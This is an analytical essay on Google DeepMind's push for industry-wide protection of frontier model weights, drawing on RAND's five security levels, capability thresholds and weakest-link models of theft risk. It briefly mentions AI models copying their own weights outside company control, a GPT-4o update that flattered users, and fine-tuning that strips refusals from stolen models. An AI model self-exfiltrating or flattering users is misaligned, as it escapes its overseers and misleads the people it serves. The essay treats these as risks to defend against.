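# Google DeepMind's call for industry-wide weight security and the collective-action problem

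## Model weights, theft and security levels

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, is one of a small number of frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles severe risks from its models. In it, DeepMind recommends how strongly developers should guard different kinds of model against theft, with the strongest protection for models that can speed up or automate AI research. DeepMind adds that these measures will do little for society unless the whole frontier field applies them. Protecting AI models therefore looks like a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each has too little reason to act alone. Whether it is one depends partly on what a thief can do with a stolen model and on what it takes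 to stop the theft.

### What a thief gets

Weight theft, or exfiltration, means copying an AI model's weights without authorisation. The weights are the numbers that computers adjust during training, using a very large body of data, until the model performs well. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, estimated in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that a thief avoids. RAND also counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, pointing to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

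A developer that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can then protect against misuse by filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and monitoring for abuse and closing accounts. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why these protections fail once somebody else holds the weights. The paper covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, but a thief is in the same technical position as a downloader. The new holder can leave out the filters, because they are separate programs. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can undo the refusals. Users have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning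 will undo the safeguards of any model. The developer can no longer monitor for abuse because requests don't pass through its servers.

The developer also loses the power to correct mistakes. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have withdrawn the update from people who had already copied its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the release of weights as irreversible. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

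To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture and computing power for inference, according to RAND. The architecture is the model's structure before training. Keeping it secret is a weak barrier, since many employees have to know it, an engineer can leave with it memorized, and a thief might work it out from the weights. Inference means running a trained model. RAND put its cost in 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that rate, a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would cost under $5,000.

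The price per token understates what it takes to start running a model, because a model of several terabytes needs many specialised chips and people who can make them work together. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on the theft of research methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat the techniques for running models quickly and cheaply as a separate asset from the weights. A thief who copies only the weights must therefore have engineers who can rebuild those techniques or adapt public ones. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that a frontier model's weights give an adversary capability it can use immediately, without further research. The need for computing power and staff limits which thieves can profit and on what scale, but it offers little protection against a government or large company that already has both.

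### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its security levels on what different attackers can do. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and listed 38 methods that could help steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to people, time, money and prior access. The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class. Each security level should stop the matching class of attacker, so security level 3 should stop OC3 attackers. RAND generally assigned a defence against a given method to the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1 for that method.

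| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation | One protective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication: staff need more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops |
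| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system |
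| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Outside production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has every control from SL1 to SL3. The SL4 measure in the table shows how a defence can exploit the size of the weights. If hardware let only one megabyte per second out of the system, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Because the hardware enforces the limit, it holds even if the attacker has taken over the software. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

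No single measure is enough to reach a security level. RAND warned that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because an intruder who finds a forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights has no need to break into the well-guarded one. It therefore called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, so a company at SL2 may keep out most opportunistic hackers and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee.

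The upper end of the scale is much less certain than the lower. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's definitions reflect this uncertainty: a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, whereas one could only plausibly claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and expected some of the necessary measures to take perhaps five years to develop and put in place. Part of that work was still ahead in 2026. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. A tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came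 eighth in importance. Confidential computing, which protects data inside special hardware while a program uses it and which RAND had already placed in SL4, came fourth.

Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles behind each of RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of concrete measures, which it expects to change substantially as research on AI security advances. RAND itself invites this reading, since it calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The choice is sensible for a security team that has to adapt to its own buildings, suppliers and software, but it makes an industry-wide recommendation harder to verify. Two developers can both say they are at level 4 while running quite different controls, and an outsider cannot check their claims against a list. The outsider would have to judge whether each system could really withstand an attack by a hundred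 specialists working for a year, a question on which RAND's own experts disagreed.

### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

RAND's scale describes how to reach a given level of protection, but not which models need it. Developers answer that question in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing these policies that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve of these companies had written one. METR found weight security measures in eleven of the twelve policies and explicit capability thresholds in nine.

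A developer that sets a capability threshold commits to act if tests show that a model has reached it. DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without mitigation may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to a disaster, then works out the minimum set of abilities the model would need. Its staff test new models for signs that they are approaching such a level. An "alert threshold" set below the level is meant to give warning before a model reaches it. Crossing the alert threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which may include tighter security for the weights, limits on how people can use the model, or both.

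Critical capability levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research itself. Companies set different thresholds for AI research. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company entirely remotely. OpenAI's was a model as useful as a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every one of its researchers. Its upper threshold included a model that produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. Meta set no separate threshold for AI research and treated it as something that could enhance a model's other capabilities. So even companies that agree in principle to guard such models may start doing so at different times.

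### Theft of a model that can do AI research

If a thief steals a model whose only dangerous skill is helping with cyberattacks, the harm could be severe, but the skill stays roughly as it was on the day of the theft. Defenders can study the same kind of attack, fix the weaknesses it exploits and use AI to find more. DeepMind cites defenders' potential to adapt as one reason for recommending less security for these models than for those that drive AI research.

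Someone who steals a model that is good at AI research can use it to design training methods, write code and analyse experiments, and then use the results to train a stronger model. That successor may have dangerous abilities that the stolen model lacked. It may also be a better researcher, which would make the next round faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights, which provide one usable model, from stolen research methods, which a thief can apply to successive generations of models. The distinction is less clear when the stolen model can invent methods.

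A rough calculation shows how much a thief could gain if a stolen model sped up its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. If a stolen model doubled the pace, the halving time would fall to four months and the yearly gain would be 2^(12/4), or 8. After two years, the thief's gain would be eight times what it would have been without the model, with no additional chips. The doubling is assumed for simplicity, and the calculation leaves out both the further speedup from better successor models and the delays of real experiments.

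Those experiments also need computing power, far more than a model uses to answer a few questions about how to carry out an attack. A small group could misuse a stolen model that helps with biological weapons by running it on modest rented equipment. A thief who wants to use a stolen model as an AI researcher to develop a series of stronger models needs large data centres for the experiments and training runs. The thieves with the most to gain are therefore likely to be governments or government-backed companies, which are also the attackers in RAND's two highest classes.

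The weights alone may be worth less to a thief than this suggests. A research laboratory also has its own software, data, records of failed experiments and working habits, and DeepMind expects the first large acceleration of AI research to come from models built into such workflows rather than from a model alone. A thief with a mature AI programme could supply much of this itself, but others would have to build it around the stolen model, at least until models can do all the work of a research team.

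## What Google DeepMind says about security across the industry

DeepMind argues for industry-wide weight security in only a few sentences of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, a footnote, and a paragraph of a blog post. The wording matters because some of these sentences are much stronger than others, and Google has changed what they imply about its own conduct.

### How the argument entered the framework

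Google published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024 without any such argument. It described five security levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. At level 4, staff would generally have no direct access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval, and specialised hardware would make it hard for well-funded attackers to find a way in. Google considered this roughly equal to RAND's level 5. Version 1.0 did not recommend a level for any capability threshold and left that for a later version.

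Version 1.0 contained a promise about Google's own conduct that did not depend on other companies. If a model passed the early tests for a threshold before the right protections were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security.

Google made its argument about the rest of the industry in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, on 4 February 2025. That version replaced Google's own security levels with RAND's and recommended one for each threshold. It also called the safety of frontier AI systems "a global public good", which is economists' term for a benefit that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, and without leaving less for others. Google asked readers to treat some of its protective measures as recommendations to the industry collectively.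 It wrote that adopting them itself would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

Google DeepMind used the term "collective-action problem" in a 2025 blog post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, though the term does not appear in any of the four versions of the framework itself. The company argued that any one developer's security benefits society much less if other developers don't apply similar measures. Because the necessary security would take time to build, it urged all frontier developers to work on it together and to move faster towards common industry standards.

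In the post, DeepMind explained why one developer's effort may achieve little, but not why a developer would decline to make the effort. A collective-action problem requires both. If strong security were cheap, or if it paid for itself by protecting a company's most valuable asset, every developer might adopt it without coordination, even if each one's share did little for society. DeepMind comes closest to naming a motive in the framework, where it repeatedly weighs strong security against "costs to innovation". It does not estimate those costs or say which security measures cause them.

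### Which claims apply to which models

In the overview of version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google refers to "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". The overview doesn't list these mitigations, but the blog post makes clear that they include security measures. A mitigation may still be worth having when its value is significantly reduced, so the sentence is compatible with the view that a developer does real good by protecting its weights when others do not.

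Google uses stronger language in the chapter on misuse, where it introduces its recommended security levels. It believes that these recommendations will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". It still leaves room for a partial benefit, because it ends the sentence by calling the recommendations "of limited social utility if not". Taken literally, "only be effective" would mean that if nine of ten developers with equally dangerous models applied the recommended security, they would achieve nothing. Google doesn't say how large the partial benefit might be or how it would grow as more developers joined.

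For the automation threshold alone, Google adds that security level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This is a demand, not an estimate of how much good the measure does. Google may want every developer to adopt level 4 regardless of what the others do, or it may be recommending level 4 only if every developer adopts it. Google joins the recommendation and the demand with "but" in a single sentence, which suggests that it meant to qualify the recommendation. Nothing else in the table entry shows which meaning it intended.

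| DeepMind's claim | Place in version 3.1 | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Some protective measures lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly | Overview | Frontier models that reach critical capabilities, without further detail |
| The recommended security levels are effective only if the entire field applies them, and of limited use otherwise | Chapter on misuse, with a footnote in the chapter on AI research | Models at any critical capability level, including the acceleration and automation thresholds |
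| The whole field must take on security level 4 | Table entry for the automation threshold | Models at the automation threshold only |

The claim about the entire field now applies to the AI research thresholds through a footnote. In version 2.0, Google treated AI research as a misuse risk and listed it in the same table as biological and cyber threats, so the claim covered it directly. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google moved AI research to its own chapter and did not repeat the claim there. It instead added a footnote, kept in version 3.1, to the sentence that introduces the security recommendations, stating that "the same caveats" apply as for misuse. That sentence introduces the recommendations for both AI research thresholds, so the claim also covers the acceleration threshold, although the table entry for that threshold does not mention other developers.

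DeepMind's claim therefore applies as much to the security Google recommends for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon as to the security it recommends for models that do AI research. The automation threshold stands out because Google repeats the claim beside that recommendation, and because this is the only place where it asks for "exceptional security" and accepts that the burden may be heavy.

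None of the versions defines "the entire frontier AI field" or "all relevant organizations". Google presents the claim as a belief, without evidence or calculation. Readers have to supply the reasoning themselves, which is that a thief who wants a certain capability can take it from whichever developer guards it least.

### The acceleration and automation thresholds

Whether the recommendations for levels 3 and 4 apply to a model depends on where it falls relative to two thresholds. DeepMind has considered both thresholds since 2024, though their names have changed and it has rewritten their definitions twice.

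| Version | Acceleration threshold | Automation threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The model could greatly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | The model could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of human labour costs | None yet |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The model can speed up AI development, or has done so, to well above the 2020–2024 rate of progress, for example to twice that rate | The model can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools | RAND levels 3 and 4 |
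| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Levels 3 and 4 |

In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google DeepMind explained why it needs thresholds for both acceleration and automation. It started with possible disasters, such as AI progress becoming too fast for human oversight and government to keep up, and identified these as the two model abilities that would contribute most to them. It expects the two to appear together in most cases, but either could raise some of the risks on its own. For example, a model could double the output of human researchers without being able to replace them. DeepMind also described these scenarios as abstract, uncertain and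 new.

The definition of the acceleration threshold has become less exact. Version 2.0 used 2020–2024 as the period for comparison and gave the example of a doubled rate, at which one year would bring as much progress as two years did before. The current text gives neither a number nor a period. Without a fixed period, the "historical rates" with which Google compares new progress could come to include years in which AI had already sped up research, which would make a gradual acceleration harder to recognise.

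Version 2.0 also covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the current definition covers a model only after someone has used it and progress has sped up as a result. A newly trained model can't meet this condition, however capable it is, because nobody has used it for long enough. But a thief who copied it in its first weeks would get the same weights as one who copied it a year later. Google's alert thresholds reduce this problem if Google raises security when a model crosses them.

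A practical reason for relying on results is that Google does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself. Its own rate of progress is therefore good evidence of what a model can do for AI research, and probably better evidence than a score on an artificial test. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack is different, because Google has to allow for outsiders who work much harder than its own testers to draw out the model's abilities.

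The thresholds are convenient for Google but awkward as a basis for an industry-wide recommendation. Another developer cannot easily find out whether its model could replace "any team of researchers at Google", so it would have to substitute its own teams, costs and past rate of progress. A small company whose researchers had achieved little before might then record a large acceleration with a mediocre model, while a leading laboratory recorded a smaller one with a much better model. As a result, two developers with equally dangerous models could apply different security in good faith.

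The cost condition for automation has become easier to meet. To reach the threshold in version 1.0, a model had to do all the work of human researchers at a fraction of the cost. A model that did it at the same cost would now qualify. In version 1.0, Google also gave a reason for concern that it later dropped, which was that full automation might lead to "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, whereas in hyperbolic growth the intervals keep getting shorter because each improvement speeds up the next.

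### The reasons for levels 3 and 4

Google argues for level 3 security for models at the acceleration threshold because a thief with unrestricted access to one could progress much faster to stronger models and to the other dangerous capabilities in the framework. Google expects that this could seriously weaken society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, perhaps for a long time. In the blog post, Google DeepMind similarly said that the uncontrolled spread of such models could make the pace of AI development hard for society to manage.

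In version 3.0, Google added a reason for not going above level 3. It expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Someone who copied only the weights would lack the laboratory's software, data and experience, so the theft would do less damage than one would expect from the model's record at Google. Google thinks this counts against security measures that would substantially slow its own research.

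This reasoning depends on the thief taking only the weights. An intruder who can reach a developer's most closely guarded files may well be able to copy the software around the model too. RAND's levels concern weights, so a developer could meet level 3 for its weights and guard its research tools less carefully. If workflows are as valuable as Google thinks, they also need strong protection, but Google doesn't recommend a security level for them.

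The attackers DeepMind worries about also differ from those level 3 should stop. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind noted that most of its scenarios for AI research involve well-resourced attackers. The governments among them fall into RAND's two highest classes, while RAND designed level 3 against crime syndicates and insiders. At the acceleration threshold, Google therefore accepts a considerable risk of theft by the attackers who could do the most with the model, in order to reduce the burden on its own research.

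At the automation threshold, Google judges the balance differently and recommends level 4 despite the possible harm to innovation. An attacker with enough computing power could use a model at this threshold to quickly reach capabilities far beyond the others in the framework. Google writes that this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving and possibly superhuman AI in an attacker's hands. It does not repeat its point about workflows here or explain why. The omission makes sense, because a model that can do all the work of a research team could probably also rebuild much of the software that the thief failed to copy.

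Google only outlines how the levels differ in practice. Level 3 may add measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, strengthen the underlying computer systems and stop data from leaving them. At level 4, a developer may also isolate the weights, strengthen data-centre security and reduce the number of places where an attacker could get in. Google does not recommend level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, for any model.

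Google wants both levels to guard against theft and against a model copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control. In arguing for level 4, it mentions "AI systems" as possible beneficiaries of unrestricted access. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for models that copy themselves, but uses it as the best reference available. A model that writes code and runs experiments inside the developer's systems resembles an employee more than an outside hacker, so limits on what insiders can do are likely to matter more against it than defences around the data centre.

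### What Google removed and what it raised

In version 2.0, Google applied the argument about the industry to its own conduct, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google thus reserved the right to do less than it recommended if other developers did less. The condition applied to the whole framework, not just weight security, so it also covered tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards on released models.

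Google deleted this condition from the overview in version 3.0. It kept the statement that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It stopped calling the measures recommendations for the industry collectively, and wrote instead that they are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole". That phrase is milder than the statement Google kept, which follows it, because a measure that is most effective when everyone adopts it can still be fairly effective when only some do. The overview of version 3.1 has the same wording.

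The company did not explain the deletion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, covers manipulation, loss of control over AI and the process of assessing risk, but not this change. The deletion could be read as a firmer commitment, because the overview no longer warns that Google may hold back if others do. But Google still ties its security partly to that of competitors, since version 3.0 also introduced a rule under which it may judge its security adequate by comparison with that of similar models.

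Over the same period, Google weakened its language about pausing. In version 1.0, it "would" pause deployment or development, or take other steps, if protections were not ready. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 replace that sentence with conditions under which Google will consider a model's risk acceptable for further development or deployment. The conditions imply that a model that fails them should not go ahead, but Google does not say so explicitly.

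The recommended security for misuse risks moved in the opposite direction. Leaving aside the AI research thresholds, which version 2.0 still counted as misuse, versions 2.0 and 3.0 had level 2 for every misuse threshold. In version 3.1, Google raised this to a new "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The new level starts from RAND's level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google's examples include:

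- a team dedicated to insider risks, and background checks on staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments, called sandboxes, for processing data from untrusted sources
- practice attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

RAND's scale covers insiders only from level 3 up, so level 2+ provides some of that protection at a lower level. It also narrows the gap between the security recommended for misuse risks and that recommended for the acceleration threshold, which has stayed at level 3 since February 2025. In the 2026 review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI governance research group GovAI welcomed the change as especially valuable at a time of growing concern about insiders at AI companies.

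Google hardly changed its reasons when it raised the security level. For biological and similar weapons, it still argues that the people who would gain most from a stolen model are unlikely to be as capable of theft as RAND's third class of attackers, which consists of crime syndicates and insiders. Those are largely the people the new measures should stop. Presumably Google has become more worried about them or has found the extra protection cheaper than it expected, but it gives neither explanation.

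The increase seems to conflict with the claim that security is of limited use unless the entire field applies it. Google raised its recommendation without waiting for other developers and kept the claim in the same chapter. If Google thought its own security did almost nothing for society while others lagged behind, it would have had little public-spirited reason to do so. But the change is only weak evidence of what Google believes. The levels are minimum recommendations for the whole field, and Google says its own security may commonly exceed them, so level 2+ could describe what it was already doing. A company also has commercial reasons to stop employees and criminals from stealing its models.

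### Where Google's own models stand

In April 2026, Google updated the announcement by Flynn and colleagues to include version 3.1 of the framework, and it mentions no later version. In October 2026, the company published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses one of its newest models. The report uses the tracked capability levels that Google introduced in version 3.1, which mark significant but less than severe risks. But it places AI research under the heading "Loss of Control", which version 3.1 does not have. This could reflect a later revision of the framework or a different way of arranging the report.

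The contents page of the Argon report lists as findings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and that some components of the research are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. An end-to-end measure covers the whole process, from an idea to a better model, so a tool that made programmers twice as fast would add little if researchers then had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

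A model reaches the acceleration threshold only when its use has substantially sped up AI progress, so if there has been no significant acceleration, Google's models should be below it. The finding about automation is less conclusive, because that threshold depends on what a model can do, and people may stay involved in work that a model could do alone, if only to check it. Still, a model that could replace any research team at a similar cost would probably have sped up AI progress noticeably, so the lack of acceleration is also evidence that Google doesn't have such a model. On this reading, DeepMind recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that it has yet to build or put to use.

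Under version 3.1, Google formally assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. But a model that speeds up AI research is likely to do so inside the company first, and thieves can copy its weights as soon as they exist. Google partly allows for this. It runs its risk management process at various points during development, and its security condition for a model at an AI research threshold covers further development as well as release. It also requires an internal review before staff use such a model for high-risk purposes, such as automating AI research.

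Google's current weight security is harder to establish. In its framework, Google recommends minimum levels and mentions that it may exceed them, but it does not state which level its own systems meet. The Argon report has a chapter on safety and security mitigations, with headings for training, safeguards during use, monitoring and account enforcement, control of the AI's actions and access for trusted users, but none for the protection of weights. The GovAI review criticised version 3.1 for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, since Google does not specify when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive. Other developers cannot tell from published accounts whether Google has reached the level it asks them to adopt.

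## How much one developer's security lowers the total risk of theft

DeepMind's claim that strong security works only if the whole field adopts it assumes that thieves will switch targets. Several developers hold models of similar capability, and a thief needs only one of them. A thief who finds one developer well guarded can turn to another, so protecting a single developer hardly lowers the total risk of theft.

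Google comes closest to saying this in the sentence before its claim about the entire field. It writes that it may adjust a recommended security level if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security, "in which case the marginal benefit of higher security is limited". In version 2.0, Google compared the model with widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, and did not mention their security. The newer wording directly links the value of one developer's security to how well others protect similar models.

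The argument also assumes that a thief can easily switch targets, and that the harm depends on whether anyone steals a model, not on how many people do. Whether several developers hold comparable models can change within months.

### Totals, weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many shared benefits don't equal the sum of individual contributions, although economists had traditionally assumed they did. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the benefit, as when each person is responsible for one link in a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines it, as when a community needs a single prize and anyone's effort might win it.

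*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies the distinction to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, the city's security depends on the sum of their efforts. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, security depends only on the height of that point. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, security depends on the best builder's effort.

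In Varian's notation, two people make efforts x₁ and x₂, and the system works with probability P(F). F is x₁ + x₂ when efforts add up, min(x₁, x₂) in the weakest-link case and max(x₁, x₂) in the best-shot case. Extra effort always helps when F is the sum, but when F is the minimum, it has no effect if it comes from someone already above the lowest level. Varian showed that a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as more people join, if effort is harder for some than for others, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard.

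DeepMind's claim about the entire field is a pure case of the weakest-link rule. The best-shot rule would apply if a thief had to steal from every developer before getting anything useful, but weight theft doesn't work that way. The rule also affects how willing people are to contribute. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up.

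### Four developers with equal models

Suppose that four developers have equally capable models and that each independently faces a 30% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The 30% is an illustration rather than an estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But a victim might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet, so that record does not support any particular figure.

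If four developers each have a 30% chance of losing their model to theft in a given year, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If one developer cuts its own risk tenfold, to 3%, the total falls to 1 − 0.97 × 0.7³, or about 67%, so the public is only slightly safer. If all four make the same improvement, the total falls to 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%.

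If the thief makes only one attempt, the result changes and depends on how the thief chooses the target. The table gives the chance that the thief obtains at least one model.

| Developers that cut their risk from 30% to 3% | Independent risk at all four | One attempt, random target | One attempt, softest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 30% | 30% |
| One | 67% | 23% | 30% |
| Two | 54% | 17% | 30% |
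| Three | 36% | 10% | 30% |
| All four | 11% | 3% | 3% |

If the thief picks a target at random, each of the four developers contributes a quarter of the possible improvement. If the thief picks the softest target, the weakest-link rule holds exactly, and total risk doesn't fall until the last developer acts. If each developer's risk is independent, the result is in between. The first developer to act lowers total risk by 9 percentage points, the second by 13, the third by 18 and the fourth by 25. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker-link" for shared benefits of this intermediate type, where every contribution helps but helps more when others have contributed too.

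If the risks are independent, DeepMind is right that one developer's security loses much of its value when others don't follow, but wrong that it works "only" if they do. The first developer to act lowers the total risk of theft by about a seventh as much as all four could together.

How much one developer's security lowers the total risk depends heavily on the starting risk. If each of four developers began at 3% and one cut its risk to 0.3%, the total would fall from about 11% to 9%, a drop of more than a fifth. If each began at 80% and one cut its risk to 8%, the total would fall only from 99.8% to 99.3%. DeepMind's pessimism about acting alone is therefore more convincing if most developers are easy to steal from than if theft is already difficult everywhere.

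Assuming independence probably overstates the benefit of acting alone. Developers buy chips and software from many of the same suppliers, so a thief who discovers a flaw in a shared product can use it against every developer that has not fixed it. In the extreme case, any attack that works on one unprotected developer works on all of them. The chance of at least one theft then stays at 30% until the last developer improves its security, as it does when a thief targets the least secure developer.

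The total risk also depends on the number of developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that merging the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence into a single project would leave a smaller attack surface to protect. In the example, going from four developers to one would cut the risk from 76% to 30%, even if no one's security improved. But thieves would presumably concentrate on the remaining developer, which would raise its risk above 30%.

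### Thieves who move to softer targets

The computer security paper *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyses a "weakest-target game", in which attackers look for the least protected victim. In the simplest version, the attacker always succeeds against that victim and leaves everyone else unharmed. In a more realistic version, the attacker chooses the same victim but can fail, and fails more often the better that victim is protected. The last column of the table follows the more realistic version.

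In their game, only the victim suffers the loss, so the cheapest arrangement for the group is to leave one member undefended as a decoy while the others buy just enough protection to look less attractive. This would be a terrible arrangement for AI models, because a thief can use a stolen model to harm people with no connection to the company that lost it. A developer slightly better guarded than its competitors may avoid a theft, and its security team can reasonably call that a success, but the public is no safer if the thief steals from a competitor instead.

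If three developers are at RAND's security level 3 and a fourth moves to level 4, an intelligence agency that level 3 cannot stop can still steal weights from the other three. The fourth developer's extra spending protects the public only against attackers who specifically wanted that developer's weights. Security already differs across the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Thieves can read these commitments when choosing a target, although the commitments are only a rough guide to a company's actual security.

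There is some evidence that skilled attackers behave this way. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, cites the F-35 fighter aircraft project, in which spies went after the less secure companies involved. Those companies worked on the same aircraft, much as AI developers might hold similar models. The case does not show what the spies would have done if every company had been secure.

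When a group of large American firms became better at finding flaws in their own software, outside researchers who search for such flaws legally turned to other firms' software. In April 2026, Anthropic had given the group early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the outside researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to the firms concerned. Those who had worked only on the software of firms with early access reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

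Weight thieves may be slower than bug hunters to switch targets. A bug hunter can start on another company's program the same afternoon, whereas RAND's fourth class of attackers may spend a year on one operation. Months spent recruiting an employee or exploring a company's network are of little use against a different company. Strong security at one developer can therefore considerably delay even a determined thief.

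### Thieves who cannot or will not switch

An employee who can access only one developer's weights cannot steal a competitor's instead when that developer improves its controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for handling AI as a matter of national security, warns that some people inside AI organisations may want to release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. A developer that makes insider theft harder reduces the total risk whatever its competitors do. The security levels DeepMind recommends for both AI research thresholds include protection against insiders.

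Other thieves want something that only one company has. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on its chip designs. Someone who wants Google's chip designs has no use for another company's. The same may be true of weights if the thief wants the model that a particular government or bank relies on, perhaps to search it for weaknesses. The owner's security then lowers the total risk of theft by as much as it lowers the owner's own risk, although it mostly prevents harm to that company and its customers.

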